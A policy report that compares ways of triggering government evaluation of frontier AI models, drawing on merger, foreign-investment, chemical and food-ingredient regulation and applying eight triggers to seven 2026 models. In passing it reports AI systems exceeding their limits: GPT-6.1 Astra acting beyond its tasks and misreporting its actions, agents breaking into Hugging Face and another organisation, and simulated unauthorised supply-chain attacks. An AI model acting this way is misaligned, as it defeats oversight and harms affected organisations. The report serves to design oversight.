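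Private evaluators can take on some of the work. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, more than four times CAISI's annual funding, though the donors may pay over several years. But money doesn't produce experienced evaluators quickly. METR lists eight reviews of developers' models, monitoring or risk reports between March and early November 2026, about one a month. Only two evaluated a model before its release. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with roughly five frontier developers, having the government run assessments could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing.

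Each trigger also relies on the same evaluators. The six METR researchers at Anthropic can't spend those weeks testing another company's model before launch, and Charnock and colleagues expect evaluation organizations to move staff from pre-release tests to work inside companies. A legislature that required both kinds of evaluation without paying to train more evaluators would probably get less of each than it had planned.

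## How firms respond to triggers in other industries

Legal triggers for evaluating frontier AI are too new for anyone to have measured how they change developers' behaviour. California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026. Triggers for reviewing mergers, foreign investments, chemicals and food ingredients are much older, and economists and auditors have measured how companies responded to them.

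### Mergers too small to report

Before 1976, American companies that wanted to merge with a competitor often did so quietly, hoping the businesses would be too entangled to separate by the time officials noticed. Congress responded with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which requires companies to notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before completing a merger above a certain size. Deal size, like training compute, is easy to measure in advance but is only a rough guide to harm. For example, a merger between the only two funeral homes in a town can create a local monopoly even if the deal is small.

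On February 1, 2001, the threshold for notifying US regulators of a merger rose from $15 million to $50 million (FTC, 2001). *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) examines the deals that companies no longer had to report. Antitrust investigations of these deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Other newly exempt mergers did not, so a general merger boom is an unlikely explanation. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies responding to the weaker scrutiny. According to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019), the extra consolidation amounted to more than $50 billion of US output in ten years.

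The old threshold had therefore discouraged companies from attempting some mergers, so officials never had to investigate them. Similarly, an AI trigger could lead developers to fix or abandon a dangerous model before submitting it for evaluation, and a count of completed evaluations would not include those cases.

Companies also seem to adjust their deals to stay below the notification threshold. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* found 28 to 45 percent more deals than expected just below the threshold between 2001 and 2019. Industries that were always exempt from notification had no such cluster, which suggests that a preference for round numbers doesn't explain it.

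In *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, Stapp (2019) objected that Wollmann had counted mergers without showing that they harmed competition. Wollmann later answered this objection for one industry, kidney dialysis clinics. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*, mergers exempt from reporting almost completely escaped enforcement and made care worse, while officials policed reported mergers effectively. Requiring notice of every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have produced about $2 billion in benefits at a cost of $10 million.

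Share prices provide weaker evidence, but from more industries. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* found that buyers and their competitors both earned higher returns in unreported mergers than in other mergers. A merger that only made the buyer more efficient would usually hurt its competitors, so their gains suggest that investors expected product prices to rise.

The merger evidence is a fairly good guide to compute and revenue thresholds, since AI developers also know the threshold in advance and have some control over their own size. But merging firms have more to gain from staying below a threshold, because doing so can let them escape a court challenge. An AI developer below the American thresholds currently avoids little more than publishing and reporting duties. Developers would have a stronger incentive to stay below them if Congress added a power to block models.

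Antitrust officials have also sought information about deals below their reporting threshold. ProMarket's *Antitrust Deregulation Is Undermining Innovation* (2023) notes that the FTC ordered Big Tech companies to disclose past deals that they had not been required to report. An AI regulator with a similar power could ask developers to list every training run that used slightly fewer than 10^26 operations.

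### Foreign investment and the power to reopen a deal

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, examines whether foreign investments threaten national security. Companies decided for themselves whether to notify it until a 2018 reform made some filings mandatory, mainly for investments in companies that develop critical technologies and for some investors backed by foreign governments. The reform also introduced a short form, called a declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days. A full notice leads to a 45-day review and sometimes a further 45-day investigation.

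| Year | Full notices | Declarations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 237 | None | 237 |
| 2018 | 229 | 20 | 249 |
| 2019 | 231 | 94 | 325 |
| 2020 | 187 | 126 | 313 |
| 2021 | 272 | 164 | 436 |
| 2022 | 286 | 154 | 440 |
| 2023 | 233 | 109 | 342 |
| 2024 | 209 | 116 | 325 |
| 2025 | 207 | 140 | 347 |

These CFIUS figures overstate the number of deals because companies sometimes withdraw and refile a notice, or follow a declaration with a full notice. They also can't show how much of the increase came from the mandatory rule, because the reform also widened the range of deals that CFIUS could review and gave companies a quicker form, and foreign investment rises and falls for other reasons.

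Many filings are still voluntary. By the companies' own account, only 51 of the 140 declarations in 2025 were mandatory. Investors filed the other 89 voluntarily, probably in part because CFIUS can review an unreported deal even after it closes, and the president can force the buyer to sell. If CFIUS clears a deal, the investors get a "safe harbor", which means the government normally can't reopen the deal unless they gave false information or broke a condition.

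This combination would also work on Tern in the earlier invented example. Submitting its riskier model had an expected cost of 30 and a benefit of 20, for a net cost of 10, while a shutdown cost 60. If passing the test ruled out a later shutdown, Tern would submit the model whenever the chance of a shutdown without a test exceeded one in six, because the expected cost of a shutdown would then be more than 10. Anthropic had no such protection when it lost Fable 5 in June.

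The threat is credible only if officials look for unreported deals. In 2025 CFIUS identified thousands of possible ones, using tips, news reports, commercial databases and intelligence. It investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested a filing for nine. In two other cases, the companies filed after CFIUS contacted them but before it made a formal request. CFIUS does not choose deals at random, so a sensitive deal is much more likely to draw a request than a typical unreported one. CFIUS also found two violations of the mandatory filing rule.

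These numbers don't clearly show whether companies are increasingly avoiding review. Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report* notes that filings fell in 2024 while formal inquiries into unreported deals rose. More companies may have been avoiding review, or CFIUS may have been searching harder. Inquiries declined in 2025, which Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) attributes largely to the long government shutdown.

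An AI regulator would need to change two parts of this system. Any safe harbor should expire after a substantial update or a fixed period because, while a company's sale is final, a model can become more dangerous after a test if outsiders build better tools for it. Officials would also struggle to find models that developers use only internally, because these don't appear in news reports or commercial databases. Officials would have to rely more on whistleblowers and records from cloud companies.

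CFIUS must by law keep even the existence of a filing confidential, but it publishes its rules, yearly totals and the number of unreported deals it pursued. Confidential reviews therefore don't require secret rules like the White House's.

### Chemicals without safety data

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. The company has to hand over any safety data it already has but does not have to generate new data. President Biden's executive order initially treated red-team results in much the same way.

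*Chemical Regulation* (2005), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, found that only about 15 percent of notices included health or safety test data. Tests could take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so companies had no incentive to run them. Companies also had to report any evidence that a chemical posed a substantial risk, so running a test could create a duty to report the results. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, reports that 67 percent of notices had no test data and more than 95 percent had none on harm to wildlife and the environment.

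The EPA could order tests itself, but it first had to show that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that people or the environment might be exposed to large amounts of it. A possible risk was difficult to show without test data. The agency had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals that were already in use when its reviews began in 1979.

The EPA usually estimated the danger of new chemicals from tests of similar molecules. Researchers who checked one set of such predictions found them highly accurate for toxicity to rainbow trout but wrong about a quarter of the time for algae growth. Similarly, an evaluator's inference that Tern-3 is safe because it resembles Tern-2 may hold for cyberattacks but fail for virology.

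Companies had submitted about 32,000 new chemicals by then, and EPA reviews had led to some action on more than 3,500. In over 1,600 of these cases, the company withdrew its notice, sometimes after the EPA said it planned to require tests or restrict the chemical. EPA officials said companies often doubted that a product would earn back the cost of testing. Without the tests, nobody could tell whether the abandoned chemicals were dangerous.

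Congress amended the law in 2016, and the EPA must now make a formal finding about the risk of each new chemical before anyone can manufacture it. This closed one gap but created a backlog. GAO reported in 2023 that the agency typically finished fewer than 10 percent of its reviews within 90 days. Requiring evaluations before AI models are released would probably cause similar delays if there were too few evaluators.

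Frontier developers already test their models far more than chemical companies tested new chemicals, partly because customers want to know how well a model works. The evidence from the chemical industry is therefore most relevant to expensive tests that don't help sell the product, such as trials of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work.

### Food ingredients that companies clear themselves

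American food companies can decide for themselves whether a new ingredient needs government review. Since 1958, food additives have needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), except for substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS). The exception originally covered ingredients such as vinegar and flour. PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026) describes how companies can also apply it to new ingredients and sell them without telling the FDA.

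The FDA has run a voluntary notification programme since the late 1990s. Holland & Knight's *From Voluntary To Mandatory* (2026) reports that the agency had filed more than 1,200 notices by March 2025, and that at least 1,000 substances had entered the market without one by 2011. Companies probably notified the FDA about little more than half of these substances, though the two figures have different dates and the second is a minimum.

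A food company can also ask the FDA to stop evaluating its notice partway through, without any regulatory consequence. Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026) counts 1,215 resolved notices, of which 231, or 19 percent, ended because the FDA stopped its evaluation. The FDA complains that some products stay on sale after companies ask it to stop. A chemical company that withdraws its notice can't start making the chemical, but a food company can keep selling the ingredient, much as an American AI developer could stop a voluntary test and release the model.

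In August 2026 the FDA proposed a rule, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), that would make notification compulsory, and it was taking comments until December 9. According to Mondaq's *FDA’s Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026), a company that failed to notify could still sell its ingredient, but the FDA would be more likely to examine it later. Companies also wouldn't have to wait for the FDA's review, which could take up to 360 days instead of 180. National Law Review's *FDA’s Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026) says they would have 18 months to comply once a final rule took effect.

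The proposal suggests that decades of voluntary notices left the agency short of information, though it is also part of the Trump administration's political campaign on food and health. Food companies have the same freedom as AI developers, who can decide under the White House framework that a model is not state-of-the-art. The comparison is weaker for well-known models, because a new OpenAI model gets far more public attention than a new food preservative.

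### Looking for the same signs in AI

These cases suggest five signs of avoidance that a regulator or researcher could look for among AI developers:

| Sign | Evidence from other industries | What to compare in AI | Where the data are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering just below a threshold | Extra mergers just too small to report | Planned and final compute of runs slightly below the threshold | Training plans, cloud bills, outside estimates |
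| Splitting or renaming a product | Food companies classing new ingredients as GRAS | Jumps in ability between versions that a developer calls minor or experimental | Version histories, benchmark scores, update logs |
| Missing safety data | About 85 percent of chemical notices without health data | Tests reported in areas that create duties and in areas that do not | Safety reports, evaluation records, testing contracts |
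| Fewer notices without less activity | Newly exempt mergers no longer reported while mergers between competitors rose | Models submitted for testing and models released or used internally | CAISI's records, public releases, chip use |
| Withdrawal partway through a review | Food notices that companies asked the FDA to stop evaluating | Evaluations that developers ended early, and whether they released the model | Evaluators' records |

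Clustering of models just below the 10^26 training-compute threshold would be hard to detect statistically. If a band just below the threshold would normally contain 10 models, chance alone would typically move the count by about √10, or 3. Even a 45 percent excess, the highest in the merger study, would add only 4 or 5. The band would need to contain about 20 models for a 45 percent excess to reach twice the usual variation, since (2 / 0.45)² ≈ 20, and about 51 for a 28 percent excess. Outside estimates of training compute are also too imprecise to show which side of the threshold many models fall on.

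Because there are only a few developers, officials could learn more from their records than from a chart of all the world's models. If Plover had cut a planned run from just above 10^26 operations to just below it the week after a law passed, the two versions of the plan would be much better evidence that it was responding to the law. The European Commission can already request such documents, but American officials mostly can't, though a law could require developers to keep them.

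Splitting or renaming releases may be the easiest sign of avoidance for outsiders to check. They can run the same benchmarks on each version of a public model and see whether a "minor" update improved its hacking score as much as the last major release did. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was labeled "experimental", and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI said was not a frontier model, would both have deserved this check, although neither label proves the company was trying to avoid a duty.

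Missing test results also need to be compared with other records. Suppose the developer Tern reports 40 coding tests for its model Tern-3 but none in virology, even though the model does very well on biology exams. Tern may be avoiding a result that would create a duty, or it may never have hired a virologist. Records of tests that Tern started and abandoned would help distinguish the two, but only Tern can see them unless the law gives an auditor access.

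A fall in submissions is meaningful only when compared with the number of models developers could have submitted, which NIST's count of evaluations doesn't include. Developers may also submit fewer models for reasons other than avoiding evaluation, such as the White House's reported request that they hold back new models from UK AISI.

### Few companies, fast change and a single dangerous model

The merger studies drew on thousands of deals over many years. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so one developer's change of policy could look like an industry-wide trend. Having so few developers also helps, because a regulator could assign someone to follow each one closely, which the FTC could never do for every company that might buy a competitor.

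AI also changes much faster. Wollmann could follow mergers for a decade after the 2001 reform, while a leading AI model typically keeps its lead for about seven weeks. By the time researchers had ten years of data on an AI threshold, its meaning would have changed many times. Legislators would therefore have to act on weaker evidence and collect it from the start, for example by requiring developers to record their planned compute before the rule takes effect.

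The largest difference is that a single model could account for most of the risk. If 100 mergers would each cost consumers $10 million, a rule that stops 90 of them prevents 90 percent of the harm. But if developers submit 19 of 20 models and withhold the only one that could help someone start an epidemic, the public is almost as exposed as if they had submitted none. An AI regulator should therefore investigate each missing model, even when developers submit most of their models.

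## Which models of 2026 each trigger would reach

To look for missing models, a regulator must know which ones its trigger should have covered. Applying eight types of trigger to seven models from 2026 shows how much the triggers differ and how often nobody outside the company can tell whether one applied.

### The seven models

Five of the models come from Anthropic and OpenAI. The one used only inside its company is the main model in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI described it as an internal research model not meant for the public. The other two are open-weight models, Mistral Large 4 from the French company Mistral and MiMo-V2.6-Pro from the Chinese phone and car maker Xiaomi. In Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, MiMo scores 46 on a general index run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the highest of the open models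 compared. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese candidate for the table, scores 36.

| Model | Release status | Training compute | Developer's yearly revenue | Reported outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Chosen customers only, April | No known figure | Far above $500 million | UK AISI, during 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Public on June 9, offline June 12 to 30, back July 1 | No known figure | Far above $500 million | US government, UK AISI and private evaluators, before launch |
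| GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations from September 3, then the public | No known figure | Far above $500 million | US government before release, and UK AISI by September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, shelved in September | No known figure | Far above $500 million | None known |
| OpenAI's internal research model | Not meant for release | No known figure | Far above $500 million | None known before the July break-in |
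| Mistral Large 4 | Preview on October 6, weights on October 29 | Near 10^25, on either side | About $200 million in 2025 | Unnamed state authorities and the EU's cybersecurity agency, from October |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Open weights, available by October | No known figure | Far above $500 million | Artificial Analysis, by October |

### How the triggers apply

The coverage table treats each column as a type of trigger that applies in every country. Some of the triggers need a more exact definition before anyone can apply them:

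- An opt-in review reaches a model if the developer reportedly let a government body test it, before or after release.
- The cyber threshold is a demonstrated ability to find and exploit flaws in well-defended systems without step-by-step human help.
- The release trigger requires a plan to offer the model, or its weights, to the general public.
- Internal deployment includes the developer's own tests.
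- A serious incident is one in which the model gets into somebody else's systems without permission.
- The annual audit covers every developer of general-purpose models that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

| Model | Opt-in review | 10^25 compute | 10^26 compute and $500 million revenue | Cyber threshold | Planned public release | Internal deployment | Serious incident | Annual audit |
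|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Reached | Reached | Not determinable | Reached | Not reached | Reached | Not determinable | Reached |
| Claude Fable 5 | Reached | Reached | Not determinable | Reached | Reached | Reached | Reached | Reached |
| GPT-6 Astra | Reached | Reached | Not determinable | Reached | Reached | Reached | Not determinable | Reached |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not determinable | Reached | Not determinable | Not determinable | Reached | Reached | Not determinable | Reached |
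| OpenAI's internal research model | Not determinable | Reached | Not determinable | Reached | Not reached | Reached | Reached | Reached |
| Mistral Large 4 | Reached | Not determinable | Not reached | Not determinable | Reached | Reached | Not determinable | Not reached |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Not determinable | Not determinable | Not determinable | Not determinable | Reached | Reached | Not determinable | Reached |

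Some of these cells rest on inference. Anthropic and OpenAI don't usually publish training compute, but Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations by June 2025, so the two companies' strongest models of 2026 are very likely above that threshold. The same argument doesn't work for 10^26, because GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5 even though it was more capable.

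Fable 5 counts under the incident trigger because it shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which broke into an outside organisation during a test. A law that treated the two products as separate models would miss Fable 5.

### Mistral Large 4

Mistral gave the number of active parameters as 49 billion when it launched the preview. With the usual formula for training compute, the model passes the EU threshold if Mistral trained it on more than about

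10^25 / (6 × 4.9 × 10^10) ≈ 3.4 × 10^13

or 34 trillion tokens. The current model card from Mistral (2026) gives 52 billion active parameters, which lowers the figure to 32 trillion. Neither the card nor the launch coverage says how many tokens Mistral used. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 15.6 trillion, and with that much text Large 4 would have taken only about 4.9 × 10^24 operations, half the threshold.

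The hardware suggests a higher total. The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end* reports that Mistral used 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. According to Yeniçağ's *Fransız yapay zekâ devi sınırları zorluyor*, training took two months. Each chip can do at most about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. Running flat out for 60 days, they would do

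3,800 × (2.5 × 10^15) × (5.2 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 4.9 × 10^25

operations. Mistral would therefore have crossed 10^25 if the chips averaged a little over a fifth of their top speed. Large training runs often do better than that, so Large 4 may well be above the threshold. But the two-month figure comes from a single newspaper, and Mistral may have used some of the chips for other work during that time.

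Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* describes three more weeks of reinforcement learning between the preview and the release of the weights, and the EU would count that training too. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reported in October that a major update would follow within two months. If Large 4 started out just below the threshold, an update could push it over.

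Mistral presumably knows the total, but news.at's *Mistral Large 4* found nothing in Mistral's documents about how the company classifies the model under the EU AI Act. Mistral lists the previous version, Large 3, as a "General Purpose AI Model", a label that does not mention systemic risk.

The 10^26 threshold is easier to rule out. Even in 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast, the chips could not quite have done 10^26 operations in two months at full speed. The revenue condition also excludes Mistral for now. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Mistral AI Reportedly Valued at $14B After $200M in 2025 Revenue* cites Forbes for the $200 million figure. But by February 2026 Mistral was earning at a rate of more than $400 million a year and aiming for $1 billion by December, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*. An audit based on the previous year's revenue could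 therefore cover Mistral from 2027, when Large 4 may already be out of date.

Large 4 got some outside testing, but only because Mistral consented to it. Before publishing the weights, Mistral opened a private channel for state authorities and cybersecurity companies to examine the model's hacking skills. news.at adds that, according to Mistral, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is testing open and closed models.

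A release trigger would clearly have applied, but its timing would have mattered. Mistral published the weights 23 days after the preview, and in that time the model's score on Terminal-Bench, which tests how well a model can use a computer's command line, rose from 28 to 41 percent. Evaluators who tested only the preview would have tested a noticeably weaker model than the one people could download. The preview also ran on Mistral's servers, where the company monitored use and blocked malicious requests. A downloaded copy has no such monitoring, and its owner can train it further. For open-weight models, the law should therefore require evaluators to test the final weights before publication, even if they have already tested a preview.

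### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. On September 28 the company confirmed that it had shelved the release (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond its task without asking and did not always tell users accurately what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model used outside tools when doing so was unsafe. The company had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits.

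A trigger based on planned release would have reached this model, because OpenAI planned to release it. Whether anyone would have tested it depends on the planned launch date. If the law required access 30 days before release, OpenAI would have had to provide the model by September 28 for a launch on or before October 28. For a launch on October 29–31, the deadline would have fallen after the company dropped the plan. A trigger based on the release itself would never have applied.

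A developer can keep using a model after shelving it. OpenAI could train a successor from GPT-6.1 Astra, or have the model write code and training data for one. A release trigger would then apply to the successor, and evaluators might never see the version that misreported its own actions. They would have little reason to look for that behaviour if further training had made it rarer or harder to notice. A drafter can prevent this by keeping the duty in force after a cancelled launch for as long as the developer uses the model or builds on it.

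Other triggers would have given officials a better chance. A trigger based on internal deployment would have covered the model from OpenAI's first tests, and one based on compute probably would have too. The annual audit would have covered OpenAI, so an auditor could have asked how the company reached its decision. A cyber threshold might also have applied, since the previous version had reached OpenAI's Critical level. But OpenAI's reported reasons for stopping the release were not about hacking skill, so a model could have passed a cyber test and still had every fault that Jain described.

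It is unclear whether OpenAI offered the model for government review, and neither side has to disclose this. The incident column is also uncertain. According to Mint, OpenAI said a different model was responsible for the September 20 incident, in which an agent in training got onto the internet. But according to Rai, OpenAI has warned that it may find more incidents as it reviews its newer models' behaviour.

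OpenAI's own staff found the problem and stopped the launch, so self-evaluation worked in this case. Outside evaluators would mainly have helped by checking what happened to the model afterwards.

### What each trigger misses

Opt-in review reached four of the seven models, and nobody outside the companies and governments can tell whether it reached the other three. It did better on the most publicised models than a sceptic might expect. UK AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra also produced a finding that OpenAI's rivals and customers could use. According to Mint, Astra was more likely in simulation than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software it relies on. The gaps are the withheld model and the internal one, for which a developer gains little publicity from cooperating.

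Consent matters less for MiMo because any government can download the weights. Transformer lists testing foreign models among CAISI's tasks, but in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, so officials could have tested MiMo without the public knowing.

The 10^25 threshold probably reaches all five American models, including the three that were never publicly released. The two open-weight models are uncertain cases. They are powerful enough to interest an evaluator, but they use few enough parameters per token to be close to the threshold. MiMo, for example, has 42 billion active parameters, so it would pass the threshold if trained on about 40 trillion tokens.

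No model is confirmed to meet the combined test of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Anthropic, OpenAI and Xiaomi meet the revenue threshold, but none of their models is confirmed to meet the compute threshold. The test can still work in practice, because a developer knows its own compute total and may have to report it. But a journalist or a rival could not show that a developer had wrongly left itself out, even though California relies on this test for most of SB 53's duties.

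The cyber threshold reaches the models whose hacking skill is already well known. Mythos had found thousands of unknown software flaws by April, Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and OpenAI put Astra at its Critical level. The internal research model took part in a real break-in. The results for the open models are harder to read. Tom's Hardware reports these scores on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, which combines three tests:

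| Model | Cyber Index | Finding and exploiting flaws end to end |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 56 | 79% |
| Mistral Large 4 preview | 50 | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with refusals | 33 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with refusals | 29 | 1% |

The American models scored so low partly because they refused some of the tasks. A threshold of 45 on this index would cover both open models but miss Astra, the only one of the four that its developer has placed at a "Critical" level. A cyber threshold therefore needs to use scores from a version of each model that does not refuse tasks.

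The release trigger misses Mythos Preview and the internal research model. Changing "public release" to "first access by anyone outside the company" would bring in Mythos Preview but still miss the internal model. Among these seven models, this small change would increase coverage more than lowering the compute threshold would.

An internal deployment trigger would reach all seven models, because every developer runs its own model before anyone else does. That result depends heavily on whether testing counts as deployment. If it didn't, we could not be certain that the trigger would reach GPT-6.1 Astra and MiMo, because outsiders don't know what work the companies gave them. The trigger also relies on developers to report models that nobody else can see, so a regulator whose rules cover all seven may learn of only five.

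An incident trigger would apply in two known cases, both only after the damage had occurred. An annual audit of just three companies would cover six of the models, but it may not include testing any of them. It could also easily miss a model such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic followed with Mythos 5 within about two months.

### Where jurisdiction changes the answer

The White House framework excludes open models, so under that version of opt-in review the cells for Mistral and MiMo both change to "not reached". Mistral's cell is otherwise "reached" only because European authorities can ask a European company for access, and Mistral agreed.

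The EU's compute threshold applies to models on the EU market, so GPT-6.1 Astra and the internal research model may not be covered despite their size. Whether it covers Mythos Preview would depend on where Anthropic's chosen customers were and how the Commission interpreted such a limited release.

MiMo's row changes most. A European or American law could apply to Xiaomi when it offers the model in those markets, but officials could not easily inspect how the company uses it in Beijing. The "Reached" entry under internal deployment is therefore realistic only for a Chinese regulator. Foreign governments' practical option is to download MiMo and test it after release, which at least lets them warn hospitals and banks about what attackers can now do.

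Open weights also limit what a government can do after a bad evaluation result. Pierre Stock, who leads science at Mistral, told Journal du Net that copies all over the internet make it much harder to cut off access, and he meant this as an advantage for customers. An order like the one that took Fable 5 offline could not remove existing copies of Large 4.

### Combining triggers

Several pairs of triggers cover all seven models, so the choice between them depends on cost and on whether the evaluation comes at a useful time. The next table counts a separate evaluation each time a trigger applies to a model. It gives ranges where public facts don't settle whether a trigger applies.

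| Triggers in force | Models reached | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Public release alone | 5 | 5 |
| Public release and annual audit | 7 | 5 model tests and 3 company audits |
| Public release and cyber threshold | 7 | 9 to 12, plus a screening test for every model |
| Public release and 10^25 compute | 7 | 10 to 12 |
| Public release and internal deployment | 7 | 12 |
| Public release, internal deployment and serious incident | 7 | At least 14 |

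Adding an annual audit to a release trigger is the simplest way to nominally cover every model, but an auditor could approve Anthropic and OpenAI without testing either of the two models that a release trigger misses. Finding out whether an unreleased model exceeds the cyber threshold would effectively require an internal-deployment trigger.

Compute is a more serious alternative, since developers can estimate it before training starts. But a model crosses 10^25 FLOP only once, often long before it is finished, and its most dangerous use may begin months later. An evaluation at the start of internal use would let evaluators check the tools and permissions the model is about to get, and a second one before release would cover the finished safeguards. Of the possible pairs of triggers, internal deployment and release leave the fewest practical gaps, provided that release includes access for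 chosen customers and that cancelling a launch does not end the duty to evaluate.

The incident trigger adds no new model to this pair, but it is still useful because an earlier evaluation can miss something. Fable 5's testers did not find the weakness that Amazon's researchers reported days after launch, and METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol did not prevent the Hugging Face break-in. Re-evaluating after known incidents would add only two evaluations for these seven models.

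The full set of three triggers would require 14 evaluations instead of 5. At three weeks each, the figure used earlier for a full evaluation, the work would grow from 15 team-weeks to 42. Evaluators could replace the first evaluation at internal deployment with a two-day screen and run the full evaluation only on models that reach the cyber threshold. If only the four known cases reached it, evaluators would need to run 11 full evaluations and seven screens, which would take about 36 team-weeks. The saving is small because most of these models are dangerous enough to need the full evaluation, and a screen would save much more among ordinary models.

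At the same ratio of 14 evaluations to 5 planned releases, a year with 40 releases would need 112 evaluations, but the hypothetical office with five teams could complete only 31 at eight weeks each. The 14-to-5 ratio is almost certainly too high for the whole industry, because two of the seven models here had known incidents and three never reached the public. Still, a legislature that adds an internal-deployment trigger should expect to pay for at least twice as many evaluations, or accept that many will be only a screen.

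Evaluators could reduce their load by examining internal use only for models trained with more than 10^25 operations and leaving smaller models to the release trigger. All five American models would probably still get an evaluation at internal use, and all but OpenAI's internal research model would get a second one before release, if giving access to chosen customers counts as release. The open models would get at least the evaluation before publication.

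### How the choice of models affects the result

Replacing one row of the table can change which trigger looks best. GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, uses 18 billion parameters per token and would need about 93 trillion training tokens to cross 10^25 FLOP. It scored 50 on the Cyber Index, the same as the Mistral Large 4 preview. If it had replaced MiMo, the compute column would probably have had a clear miss, and a filter at 10^25 would have left only the release trigger to cover a model skilled at hacking.

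DeepSeek V4 Pro would have changed a different column, the one for the revenue-based audit. DeepSeek is a private company without Xiaomi's phone and car sales, so an outsider could not easily tell whether the audit covered it. With 49 billion active parameters, the model has the same 34-trillion-token threshold as the Large 4 preview.

The seven models are also all large general-purpose systems near the frontier, and five of them come from two companies. Adding a specialised biology model or a small distilled model like Wren's would make every compute and revenue trigger look worse. A sample of 50 ordinary business chatbots would make the internal-deployment trigger look wasteful, because officials would receive a report on each and learn almost nothing.

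The internal research model introduces the most serious bias. The public knows about it only because its agents broke into Hugging Face, so it was bound to be marked "reached" in the incident column. An internal model that had caused no known incident could not have been chosen for the table. Neither an incident trigger nor a release trigger would have any known cases among such models.
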